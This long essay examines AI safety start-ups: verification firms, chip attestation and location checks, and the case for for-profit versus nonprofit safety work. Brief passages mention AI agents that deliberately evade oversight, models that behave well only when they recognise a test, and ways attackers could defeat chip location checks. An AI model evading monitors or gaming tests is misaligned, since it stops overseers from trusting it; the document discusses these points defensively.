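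Sequent grew out of a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language used on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Charles Cooper, who leads Vyper and is Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced the flaw in 2021, and in July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects, according to *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026). Ramana Kumar, a former DeepMind safety researcher, offered to help prove the compiler correct, and the two men went on to found Sequent.

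The attack also exposed a limit of proofs about source code. If a compiler mistranslates a correct program, the compiled program may break rules that the source code obeys. Kumar had already helped create CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to the processor's instructions. Anthropic and Theorem instead avoided the problem by writing their proofs about compiled code.

Engineers using Sequent's product, Alan, write safety rules in plain language. AI then searches for a proof, and HOL4 checks it. For one type of Curve's pools, which hold money from many depositors, Alan has proved that no user can take out more than a set limit, whatever they do and in whatever order. Curve is close to an ideal first customer because the rule is short and exact, and breaking it would cost a known amount of money. As with other proofs, the value of this one depends on whether the formal version of the rule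 means what the engineers intended.

Part of Sequent co-founder Kumar's research was in AI safety, but he did that work at DeepMind, a frontier developer. Dina doesn't mention a fellowship, university laboratory or nonprofit in the company's history, so Sequent doesn't clearly count as a spinout.

All three companies also face competition from frontier developers. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the Lean FRO challenged the Lean community to verify Signal. DeepMind later proved properties of Signal's compiled encryption code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to match the program's instructions to the specification, plus 1.2 million for the underlying reasoning. The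 agents flagged about 1 per cent of the work for people to review. DeepMind published the paper and the proof. If developers keep releasing work like this, small companies will find it hard to sell general proving ability, so they may do better in fields where they know what customers need to prove.

### How outsiders can check a chip

Compute verification often starts with attestation, a way for a chip to provide evidence of what software it is running. A typical check has five steps:

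1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. When a job starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. An outside verifier sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

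The job usually runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that these environments keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it. A hospital could therefore send patient records to a rented machine without letting the machine's owner read them. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe or where the chip is.

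Cryptography can do part of the same job without relying on a secret inside the chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system from Anthropic and three partners that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with running the model normally, so an operator who wanted a proof of every reply would need roughly 72 GPUs to do the work of one. Until that overhead falls sharply, hardware attestation will be more practical for most uses.

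### How signal delay limits location

A location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, the distance d between them satisfies:

d ≤ v × t / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer, because someone cheating might send signals by radio, which is faster than fibre.

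If the server is in Paris, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't in China, but not that it's in France, because London, Berlin and Milan are all within 1,000 kilometres of Paris. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of them all. To show that a chip is in a small country such as Luxembourg, the replies would have to be much faster. A limit of 30 kilometres requires a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply.

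A delay can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. A slow network could make a law-abiding owner fail the test, so a slow reply alone wouldn't prove that anyone had smuggled the chip. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. Somebody who extracts a chip's secret key could put it in a cheap device near the server, and the device would answer for the chip while the chip itself ran on another continent. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a national system might have to tell millions of chips apart.

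### Lucid Computing and TamperSec

Lucid Computing builds computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of where and how an AI job ran. It also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a processor is in. The standard uses physical limits on distance like the one above, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*.

Lucid's link to a research programme is weak. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then co-founded another company, Normative, before Lucid. His co-founder, Greg Kollmer, worked on a wireless network for detecting landslides as an engineering student at Columbia. MATS doesn't connect Lucid with a project at either university. Lucid now mentors MATS fellows, but it doesn't appear to have come from a fellowship itself.

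Such evidence could be useful to companies that have to control where their data goes. A European bank, for instance, might need to show that an AI supplier had kept its customers' data in Europe. The bank wants to follow the rules and can choose a cooperative supplier, whereas a smuggler would be trying to defeat the check and might have physical access to the chip.

Lucid's suggested projects for MATS fellows include finding out what an attacker with physical access could do, and which location guarantees would hold under real network conditions. Open testing is sensible, but customers might reasonably want the answers before relying on the certificates. There is little public evidence so far of how well Lucid's system withstands a determined attack.

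TamperSec makes sealed enclosures for AI hardware, with sensor layers that detect physical tampering. In a hiring post, jonathan h says the enclosures stop attackers from stealing data or model weights (the numbers that training produces) and from disabling safeguards on the chip. He argued in a comment that a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild tiny circuits, can make edits as fine as about 7 nanometres.

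*AI Chip Enclosures*, an unsigned plan for a for-profit company with a similar aim, describes wrapping AI chips in a "physical unclonable function", a layer with tiny random variations from manufacture. A device can measure the layer and derive a key from the result. Drilling through the layer would change the measurement and destroy the key, and an attacker couldn't reproduce the variations in a replacement. The plan compares the technology to the seismometers that made it possible to agree on a full nuclear test ban because they could detect underground tests.

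TamperSec's known supporters, Catalyze and Entrepreneurs First, are incubators rather than research programmes. Its idea draws on research into compute governance, the use of chips to enforce rules on AI, but that doesn't make it a clear spinout. The hiring post lists no customers, and there is as little public evidence of the enclosure's strength as there is for Lucid's system. A convincing test would have a skilled outside team try to reach sealed chips, and would report how long it took, what it cost and whether the sensors detected the attempt.

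### The dependence on export rules

American export controls restrict where companies can sell advanced AI chips, but officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip is after the sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay-based checks as the most promising approach. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that location reports could also help honest owners show that they hadn't diverted their chips, which might reduce their paperwork.

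A law requiring such checks would create demand, though perhaps not for start-ups. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, supports an American bill called the Chip Security Act and argues that location checks can use the attestation features already in modern chips. Chip companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. Nvidia has already built optional location software on these features, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). If Nvidia gives customers a free tool that satisfies regulators, Lucid would have to sell something more, such as evidence that doesn't come from the chipmaker.

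The think tank IFP argues that software alone isn't secure enough because it can be tampered with cheaply in many ways. It proposes putting a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate verifying processor on AI chips. If regulators agree, TamperSec's market could grow much larger, but the enclosures would probably have to be installed at the factory. Nvidia and its suppliers would then decide whether to buy from TamperSec or make their own.

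The right level of protection depends on who might cheat. A smuggler who resells a few hundred chips may not have the equipment to alter them at nanometre scale, so a software check could catch many ordinary cases. A government hiding a training run from treaty inspectors could afford the equipment and would own the building. Enclosures are most useful against such a government, but governments have not yet agreed on a treaty that would require them. TamperSec could sell sooner to developers who want to protect their model weights from thieves, since they have a reason to buy enclosures whatever happens to the export rules.

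## The arguments over commercial safety companies

A cryptocurrency exchange that buys proofs from Sequent does so to solve its own problem. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of the field's work customers would buy for that reason, and about how looking for customers affects the people who do it.

Much of the published case for companies comes from people with a stake in them. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, by the consultancy AE Studio, makes that case and invites wealthy investors to ask about safety start-ups the firm has come across. *Don't default to nonprofit*, by Carol N and Austin at Manifund (2026), advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Manifund is a nonprofit, but it covers most of its costs with a 5 per cent fee on donations made through its platform.

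### Capital, staff and reach

Companies can raise money from people who would never donate. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of Manifund, estimated that the world was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hundreds of millions on safety. AE Studio adds that investors may pay for speculative experiments that established organisations are too cautious to fund, because the investors would share in the rewards if an experiment worked.

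Companies also have more potential sources of funding when one backer drops out. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit* gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in its six months of operation. When the fund collapsed in 2022, AI safety and related causes lost hundreds of millions of dollars in expected funding.

But investors usually want their money spent on growth. Apollo raised its seed round for a product team, and Gray Swan planned to spend part of its Series A on sales. A dollar of venture capital therefore tends to fund less safety research than a dollar of grants, so how the two compare depends on how much safer the product itself makes AI.

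Equity helps with hiring, and Austin thinks it also gives successful founders independence. They can use their shares to pay for their next project, whereas the founder of an effective charity must first persuade grantmakers that the charity was effective. Ben Stewart, who works for the grantmaker Longview but was giving his own views, replied that this only moves the judgement from grantmakers to a company's board, which has more reason to reward profit than social benefit. He agreed that companies reward exceptional success much better than charities do. He thinks funders should fix that, and noted that the head of the Gates Foundation already earns $1.7 million a year.

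A company can also put safety tools into systems that frontier developers don't run. When a bank builds a customer-service agent on another developer's model, each request may pass through the bank's own software, a filter and a monitor as well as the model. A start-up can sell a check at any of these points, and the bank can buy it without having a view on AI risk. Gray Swan's filter reaches Snowflake's customers in roughly this way. A research paper would help the bank only if someone there read it and built the tool.

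The last argument of this kind is that profits can pay for safety work later. Carol N and Austin point out that the field is funded today because people such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started companies. They expect the next wave of funding to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* adds that successful founders would be good at persuading other rich people to give, though it acknowledges the worry that founders' values may change along the way.

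This is a reason to start any profitable company, not specifically a safety company. Moskovitz made his money in social media, and shares in Anthropic and OpenAI are valuable because those companies build the models that the field worries about. A small safety company may also yield less than its founders hope. The two founders in the earlier seed-round example owned 63 per cent of their company, so they would get about $126 million if it sold for $200 million. If one such company in twenty reached that price, the rest were worth nothing and the founders gave away half their proceeds, donations would average about $3 million per company started. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo slightly more than that in two grants.

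### What a buyer can observe

Customers respond faster than donors. Carol N and Austin put the gap between fundraising rounds at 3 to 12 months, while a company may learn within days or even seconds whether people want its product. Dave Orr, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit*, says nonprofits can easily drift into work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing. BlueDot, quoted in the same essay, sees sales as a test of whether people want a product.

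In the discussion of *Should you start a for profit AI safety org*, someone replied to Orr that customers can only say whether a product helps with their immediate problems, not whether it helps with AI safety. AE Studio similarly concedes in a footnote that a company guided by its customers is following society's perception of reality. It thinks this drawback is often worth accepting when the whole problem is too big for anyone to know if they are making progress.

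How much the objection matters depends on what the company sells. Suppose 500 businesses use the same monitor for their AI agents. Without it, each would lose data to a careless agent about ten times a year. If the monitor stops nine in ten of these accidents, every customer will notice the drop within months.

Suppose the monitor should also catch agents that deliberately evade oversight, and that a single business would have a serious case once every 10,000 years on average. Across 500 customers, that is one case every 20 years. A monitor that missed every such case would get the same reviews and renewals as one that caught them all.

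| What the seller promises | What the buyer can observe |
|---|---|
| Low cost, high speed and few false alarms | Nearly everything, within days |
| Fewer common accidents, such as deleted files | Most of the effect within months, given good records |
| Resistance to attack | Results against the attacks that somebody has tried |
| Correct code | Whether the proof passes, but not whether the specification is complete |
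| A model that behaves well outside tests | Very little, if the model can recognise a test |
| A lower chance of a rare disaster | Nothing in most years |
| Less harm to outsiders | Sometimes a good deal, but the buyer has little reason to look |

Revenue is therefore a good guide for a company trying to prevent file deletion, but a poor one for a company trying to prevent an AI takeover. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with some medical treatments. Buyers of these goods usually have to rely on experts.

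Frontier developers come closest to being expert buyers. They can test a monitor by planting sabotage and counting how often the monitor catches it, so they do not have to wait for real sabotage, which is rare. The planted sabotage still has to resemble the real thing, and developers have their own reasons to prefer a reassuring result, as the arrangements for paid evaluations showed. But selling a product and improving safety are most compatible in outside testing of this sort. Even a good evaluation has little effect if no developer adopts it, so finding a buyer is part of the safety work.

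Donors can't observe a disaster that didn't happen either. A grant-funded team that studies deliberate sabotage has to rely on the opinions of other researchers, which may be wrong for years. Its advantage is that those researchers are at least trying to judge the right thing.

### The tax and scale comparison

American donors can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, and Carol N and Austin calculate how much less funding a company can get without this deduction. Someone who earns $100 and pays tax at 37 per cent has $63 left to put into a company. If the same person gives to a charity instead and deducts the gift, the charity can have the full $100, which is about 59 per cent more.

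They compare this with an extra 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold, which they say is worth "way more". If the company otherwise stays the same size, its expected size is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

With a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold, the company comes out 90 per cent ahead of one with no chance of growth, against 59 per cent for the charity. The company's lead over the charity is not wide, and the two would be level if its chance of growing tenfold were about 6.5 per cent.

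Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. In the table below, 1 stands for the good done by a company that stays at its original size.

| Assumptions | Company | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Carol N and Austin's figures | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| The company also has a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold | 2.89 | 1.59 |
| The company has a 30% chance of failing, and the charity has none | 1.60 | 1.59 |
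| A company that grows tenfold does half as much good per dollar | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| The charity has a 10% chance of growing tenfold, and the company 20% | 2.80 | 3.02 |

The second row shows why people who believe in very large successes favour companies so strongly. A 1 per cent chance of growing a hundredfold adds more than the whole tax deduction. The fourth row shows the critics' worry. If the company grows by moving towards whatever sells, it may do less good with each dollar in the very case that was supposed to justify the risk.

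In the last row, the company keeps its extra 10 percentage points and still does worse than the charity, because the tax advantage also applies to all the money a large charity raises. This case would have seemed implausible when few safety charities could expect to grow much, but Timaeus's funding has since grown far more than tenfold.

The 59 per cent figure applies only to donors who pay the top rate of tax and can deduct the whole gift. A foundation that already holds the money gets no new deduction when it makes a grant. The comparison also treats an investment as a gift, though an investor gets shares in return and may be willing to put in much more. Carol N and Austin offered the calculation as a rough illustration. Only the tax rate in it is known, so it is most useful for showing that the decision depends on guesses about growth and drift.

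### What the market leaves out

A business has good reason to pay for protection against its own losses, but it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion uses an AI system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $100,000 a year because it can lose only the $1 billion it is worth. Removing the danger would therefore be worth up to $10 million a year to society, but no more than $100,000 a year to the company.

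Some supporters of commercial safety companies accept that profit alone is unlikely to address every danger. Ralston, whose fund invests only in for-profits, includes authoritarian control through mass surveillance and the loss of any shared sense of reality among the dangers it probably won't address. He thinks these call for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. Laws on liability or compulsory audits could also make companies pay for more of the risk they create, but a start-up can't count on such laws being passed before it runs out of money.

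Stewart objects more generally that both profit and impact vary enormously between organisations, with profit probably varying more. He thinks that to do exceptionally well at either, founders usually have to make it their overriding aim, which means putting the other second. If a founder were choosing among 100 possible products, the most profitable probably wouldn't be the one that does most for safety, even if safer products tend to sell better.

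Stewart expects most successful companies to do well on either profit or safety and only moderately on the other. If a company is profitable but does little for safety, he doesn't much care whether it exists. If it does a lot for safety but earns little, he thinks it might as well have been a nonprofit. He allows for exceptions and agrees that founders should consider both companies and nonprofits. But he may dismiss the second case too quickly, because a company that only breaks even no longer needs donations. While grants are scarce, that leaves more money for work that nobody will buy.

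Investors can make the tension worse by rewarding growth. AE Studio proposes building up a group of investors who would back technically sound bets without demanding quick profits. The specialist funds that invested in Apollo and Lucid Computing are a start, but they are small, and a growing company will probably need money from ordinary investors later.

Investors also bear only part of the risk created by the companies they fund. They can lose only the money they invested, but a successful start-up can return a hundred times that amount. Backing many bold founders therefore makes sense for a venture fund, but less sense for society if one of those founders could do serious harm, for example by selling a monitor that gives false confidence. The usual reply is that a small safety company can hardly make things much worse when so many people are already trying to make AI more powerful. That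 is plausible for most start-ups, but anyone who believes it of their own company should also be modest about how much good the company can do.

### Secrecy and faster deployment

Companies have a reason to keep useful findings to themselves. Gray Swan's attack records would interest many researchers, but a rival could use them to build a competing filter. Supporters reply that the choice may be between private research and none. They are right if the company brings new people and money into the field. But if it hires researchers who would otherwise have published the same work at a nonprofit, the public loses access to some of that work.

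Nonprofits also withhold research, as Apollo's interpretability team did at first for safety reasons. Some companies publish a lot, including results unfavourable to their products, such as Goodfire's finding that training can make a probe unreliable. But commercial secrets may stay valuable for years, while a nonprofit can share research it withheld for safety reasons once the danger passes.

Another worry is that safety tools will lead people to use AI where they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a monitor stops 80 per cent of the serious mistakes that a company's agents make. If the company then feels safe enough to run ten times as many agents, it will have twice as many serious mistakes as before. If it runs fewer than five times as many, it will have fewer serious mistakes than before. The monitor's effect therefore depends on how much the fear of mistakes had limited the company's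 use of agents.

AE Studio addresses a related objection, that safety start-ups will make AI more capable. It argues that their contribution would be negligible because far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This is a reasonable answer about research, but it doesn't settle whether safety start-ups will increase deployment. A convincing safety product might persuade a cautious hospital to buy a model when better capabilities alone would not.

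AE Studio also takes seriously the risk that product-focused companies will develop methods that work on current models but fail on more powerful ones. It suggests that people could detect such a failure and use it as evidence. But someone would have to look for the failure, and a company whose product depends on the method would probably be less eager than others to do so.

### Grants as an alternative

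Grants and academic publishing distort research too. A team that needs another grant may choose a topic its funder already likes, and a researcher who needs a conference paper may prefer a neat result to an important one. Carol N and Austin think that any organisation tends to move towards whatever brings in funding, and that no source of funding perfectly matches an altruistic mission. AE Studio says nonprofits and governments can also pretend to solve problems.

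The critics' best response is that the need to please customers distorts research more than the need to please funders. A funder who cares about AI safety may have poor judgement, but a grantee who pleases that funder will probably still be working on AI safety. A customer may not care about it at all. This gives nonprofits an advantage as long as funders are reasonably well informed. It also gives a small number of funders a great deal of power, and if they share a blind spot, no one else will fund the work they overlook.

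Carol N and Austin don't recommend companies for everything. They think nonprofits are a better fit for basic research, public advocacy, work for people who can't pay, and watchdogs that would otherwise take money from the AI companies they watch. These exceptions cover a large part of what Timaeus, Simplex and METR do, though Carol N and Austin are still keen to find ways of turning some of this work into business.

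The case for companies also weakens if philanthropic money stops being scarce. Manifund's 2025 talk predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety. Stewart argued that such sums could make grants faster and larger, so founders could spend less time fundraising and charities could grow more ambitiously. He found it odd to expect so much philanthropic money and still conclude that founders should seek other funding. He suggested that the near future might be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious nonprofit.

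Austin doubted that raising donations would become much less painful. Two of Manifund's own projects had stalled for weeks or months while each possible funder asked why another wasn't paying. Carol wondered whether a lack of money was really limiting grantmakers. If they were mainly afraid of funding something harmful or mediocre, more money wouldn't speed them up. Stewart accepted that money alone wouldn't solve this but was more optimistic, partly because funders with plenty to spend have less reason to worry about who pays.

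Austin also proposed combining the two systems. New organisations would start as companies and sell shares to early investors. Large philanthropic funders would act as the final customers, paying prizes for useful work once it was completed. For example, a funder might promise $20 million for a monitor that catches 95 per cent of planted sabotage in a test run by outsiders, and investors might then back several companies to attempt it.

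The proposal is attractive because it would create demand for safety that ordinary customers don't buy, but that safety would still be hard to judge. Austin admits that deciding what happened and how much it was worth would take teams of skilled grantmakers, and the companies would learn to please those teams just as they now learn to please customers.

### What Delaware law requires

Founders who worry about mission drift can write their purpose into the company's legal structure, usually by forming a public benefit corporation. For those formed in Delaware, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to weigh the shareholders' interests, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people materially affected by what the company does.

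The law requires directors to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director meets the duty with a decision that is "both informed and disinterested", unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. If an interpretability company's board closed its basic research team to sell more debugging software, a court would probably leave the decision alone, provided the directors had read a proper report, had no conflict of interest and thought the extra revenue would help the company last.

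Directors owe no duty to the public merely because the charter promises it a benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

In the earlier seed-round example, the two founders, the accelerator and the seed investor would each hold enough shares to sue, but the specialist safety fund, with less than 1 per cent, would not. The fund is the shareholder most likely to object if the company drifted away from safety, but to sue it would need support from the other shareholders, who might have caused the drift.

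The company must also report to its shareholders at least once every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress and the facts about that progress. The Delaware Code doesn't require the company to publish this report or have an outsider check it, though the company can commit itself to both. A safety company could easily make these commitments, and they would let outsiders notice a change of direction early.

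These rules set no special majority for removing the public benefit from the charter, so the ordinary amendment rules apply. Founders with most of the votes and a cooperative board could usually turn the company into an ordinary one. They can make this harder by writing a higher threshold into the charter at the start.

A Delaware nonprofit without shareholders also can't convert by merging with a public benefit corporation. Selling assets to a new company, as Ought and Apollo did, avoids the need for a merger.

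### Giving control to outsiders

Some companies go further and give power to people who have no financial stake in them. The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls these people "Alignment Stewards" in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, which uses OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control, and Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to choose some of its directors. Apollo's mission seats are a weaker version of this, since the other directors can outvote the directors who hold them.

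Weiss's main objection is that formal power is only one source of control over a company. Venture investors usually pay in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to care what they think, whoever sits on its board. Suppliers of computing power and famous founders can have similar influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered him a job, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back five days later.

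Weiss uses a worked example to show that outsiders may give in to an investor even if they care only about the public. In the example, they run a company that is about to release its first product. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 units more to society but less profitable. The investor threatens to stop all funding, which would close the company, unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature.

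| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | Decision if left alone | Decision under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close the company | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last case, the outsiders accept the investor's terms because a worse product still does more good than no product. Such threats would fail only if the outsiders put safety above everything else, which Weiss thinks would also harm society by keeping useful products from it. The example suggests that a safety company can protect its mission with cash reserves and several sources of income, as well as reserved board seats. Charities face similar pressure from donors who renew grants each year, although donors are more likely than investors to ask for the safety feature.

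Outside directors may also judge badly, for example by blocking something harmless out of mistrust. Weiss distinguishes technical skill, which helps a director understand what a product might do, from policy skill, which helps a director foresee its effects on society. Founders nearly always know their technology better than outsiders do, especially before there is a product to inspect.

This problem is probably less serious for the spinouts than for the companies Weiss studied. A mission director at a testing company will probably have to decide whether to drop a line of research or take a customer who wants control over publication, and an informed outsider can judge those questions fairly well. The director doesn't have to decide whether a powerful new model is safe to release.

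Weiss is also sceptical about capping investors' profits, as OpenAI once did. Suppose an investor owns half of a company that should sell for $100 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the price to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An ordinary investor gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor whose return is capped at $50 million cannot gain from the feature and loses $2.5 million on average, so has a financial reason to oppose it. A much higher cap would have no effect on the decision.

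Weiss thinks the public benefit corporation adds little to what an ordinary company can already do. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can usually justify spending on safety as good for shareholders in the long run, and investors rarely sue founders because other founders would hear about it. He also reports that nobody is known to have sued in Delaware to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission.

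A veto could be more effective than the general duty to balance interests. Delaware lets a company agree not to take specified actions without the consent of a particular person or body. A testing company could give an outside trustee a veto over selling the business, removing the public benefit or signing away its right to publish. Weiss warns that such agreements could be challenged if they conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, although he expects few challenges to succeed.

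Any unusual arrangement may also put off investors. Weiss thinks they will tolerate one from a celebrated company, but a typical start-up will have to accept a lower share price or lose the investor to a simpler deal. He calls the approach "fragile". In a summary of an earlier draft for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, he suggests that these structures may be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

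Apollo reserved mission seats and was still offered more money than it wanted, which partly counters the argument that such seats deter investors. But several of its investors specialise in AI safety and may have found the seats attractive. A later round led by an ordinary venture fund would be a better test.

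## What happened to research after groups became companies

Few AI safety companies are old enough for anyone to have followed them for years both before and after they took investors' money, which is what it would take to establish whether such companies usually abandon their purpose. Critics often claim that nearly all of them eventually do, while supporters reply that nobody has listed enough cases to establish a pattern. But a handful of groups have left enough of a record to examine.

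### Signs of drift

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a company has drifted from its mission, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What would suggest drift | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of published work | Fewer papers on the problem the group set out to solve | The problem proved too hard |
| Share of work made public | Results go only to customers | The group thinks publication would be dangerous |
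| Staff moves | Researchers leave when the plan changes | Other employers pay more |
| Product | Customers use it for something unrelated to the founding aim | Sales pay for research elsewhere in the company |
| What would have happened otherwise | The group had the money and people to carry on | The group would have shrunk or closed |

The last kind is the hardest to establish, and it can overturn the others. Suppose a nonprofit with ten researchers publishes twelve papers a year, eight of them on deception in AI models. It becomes a company, doubles its staff and still publishes twelve papers, but only four are on deception. This looks like drift, but the nonprofit's main grant may have been about to end. If it would otherwise have shrunk to five researchers who published six papers, four of them on deception, the conversion did not reduce its output on that subject.

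Some supporters of companies add that drifting from the original plan is good when the plan was bad. This is fair if the founders found that the plan wouldn't work, but less persuasive if they found only that it wouldn't sell. Companies' own accounts seldom make clear which happened.

The evidence from the companies described so far is mixed. Apollo's public output has not clearly fallen since its conversion. Leap Laboratories and Theorem both stopped working on their founders' original research problems, but it is hard to tell how much customers or investors influenced either change.

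### Ought and Elicit

Ought sold Elicit in September 2023, so this case has a longer record than most. In its early experiments, Ought split a hard question into small pieces and gave each to a different person, to see whether people who saw only fragments could reach a good answer together. If they could, people might be able to check an AI system's reasoning in the same way, one small step at a time.

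Ought's staff built Elicit, an AI research assistant, while Ought was still a nonprofit. They said the product suited their agenda unusually well, because a method based on reasoning steps that people approve needs users who care about reasoning and have hard problems to solve. They also liked building things, and a product gave them quicker feedback. They doubted they would have built one if they had been working on a more theoretical problem, such as how to elicit knowledge from a model.

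The biggest change at Ought, from running experiments to building software, came before Elicit became a company, so Elicit's investors can't have caused it. A study that began with the sale would miss this change, and one that compared Ought's first years with Elicit's latest ones would wrongly attribute all of it to the company.

The stated mission hardly changed at the sale. Ought wanted progress in machine learning to help people find good answers to challenging questions, and Elicit said it aimed to scale up good reasoning, starting with researchers. The new company put more emphasis on practical help with research and claimed more than 200,000 monthly users, including people at OpenAI and the drug companies Genentech and Novartis.

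The list of users shows why the mission statement is weak evidence. A tool that speeds up the reading of scientific papers is as useful to a drug company or a frontier developer as to a safety researcher. It may well do a lot of good in medicine, but it is now less closely connected to Ought's original question of how people can check reasoning that is too long or difficult for any one of them to follow.

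The best evidence in favour of the sale is that the three directors who approved it were known for their work on risks from AI and had no stake in the new company. They were Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano, who also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. They concluded that selling was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and that it was financially prudent given the value of the shares Ought received. Their judgement deserves more weight than the founders' would, but they could not yet know what Elicit would do with the money.

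The work Ought gave up is easier to see because no sizeable nonprofit team stayed to continue the experiments. Conversions in general have this weakness, though Apollo at least kept a research division inside the new company.

Carol N and Austin point out that Apollo and Elicit both said they set up companies so that they could scale up. Elicit has reached a large audience. User counts measure how far a product has spread, but a safety research group would also want to know whether anyone now understands the original problem better.

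### Conjecture

Conjecture, a London company that funded its alignment research with venture capital, comes closer to what critics fear. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it around the beginning of 2022. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjecture*, the founders and early staff mostly came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and publicly released large language models. Its backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Collison brothers (founders of the payments company Stripe), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

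EleutherAI was a loose group with no formal supervision, so Conjecture is a borderline spinout. It is still one of the few companies that raised venture capital mainly to do alignment research and ran long enough to reach an end.

The company began by working on new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability methods that would work on large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The first of these produced simulator theory, which treats a language model as something that can imitate many characters rather than as a single agent with its own aims. Safety researchers outside the company seem to have liked this theory more than most of the company's other work. The two people who developed it, publishing together as janus, left in late 2022.

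Conjecture's interpretability work also had a lasting influence. One researcher writes in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) that he got into interpretability at Conjecture and helped start the boom in sparse autoencoders. This is his own assessment, but the method did spread widely soon afterwards.

Conjecture then shifted its effort to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems from limited, humanlike steps of reasoning that a user could follow and check. Many of its interpretability researchers left after this change, including Lee Sharkey, who later helped launch Apollo.

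These departures are a sign of drift by the measures above, but they don't show that investors caused it. Cognitive emulation was a safety proposal, and a company looking for quick revenue could have found easier things to sell. Outside criticism of Conjecture also calls for caution. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a long public critique of the company, has two anonymous authors, one a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience. They warn readers not to assume that they are unbiased or have nothing to gain.

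Money seems to have mattered more in 2025, when Conjecture turned towards a product. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of Leahy's talks and writing, cites his retrospective on the company as an example of how a shortage of funds and commercial competition can redirect a safety research agenda. The summary is second-hand, so it can't establish how much each pressure contributed. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

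Venture capital also made some of the research possible. According to the same summary, Leahy founded the company partly because volunteers at EleutherAI found it hard to sustain safety research. If the same people would otherwise have worked only in their spare evenings, investors paid for several years of alignment research that might not have happened. A grant could have funded the same work, perhaps for longer, if a donor had offered one.

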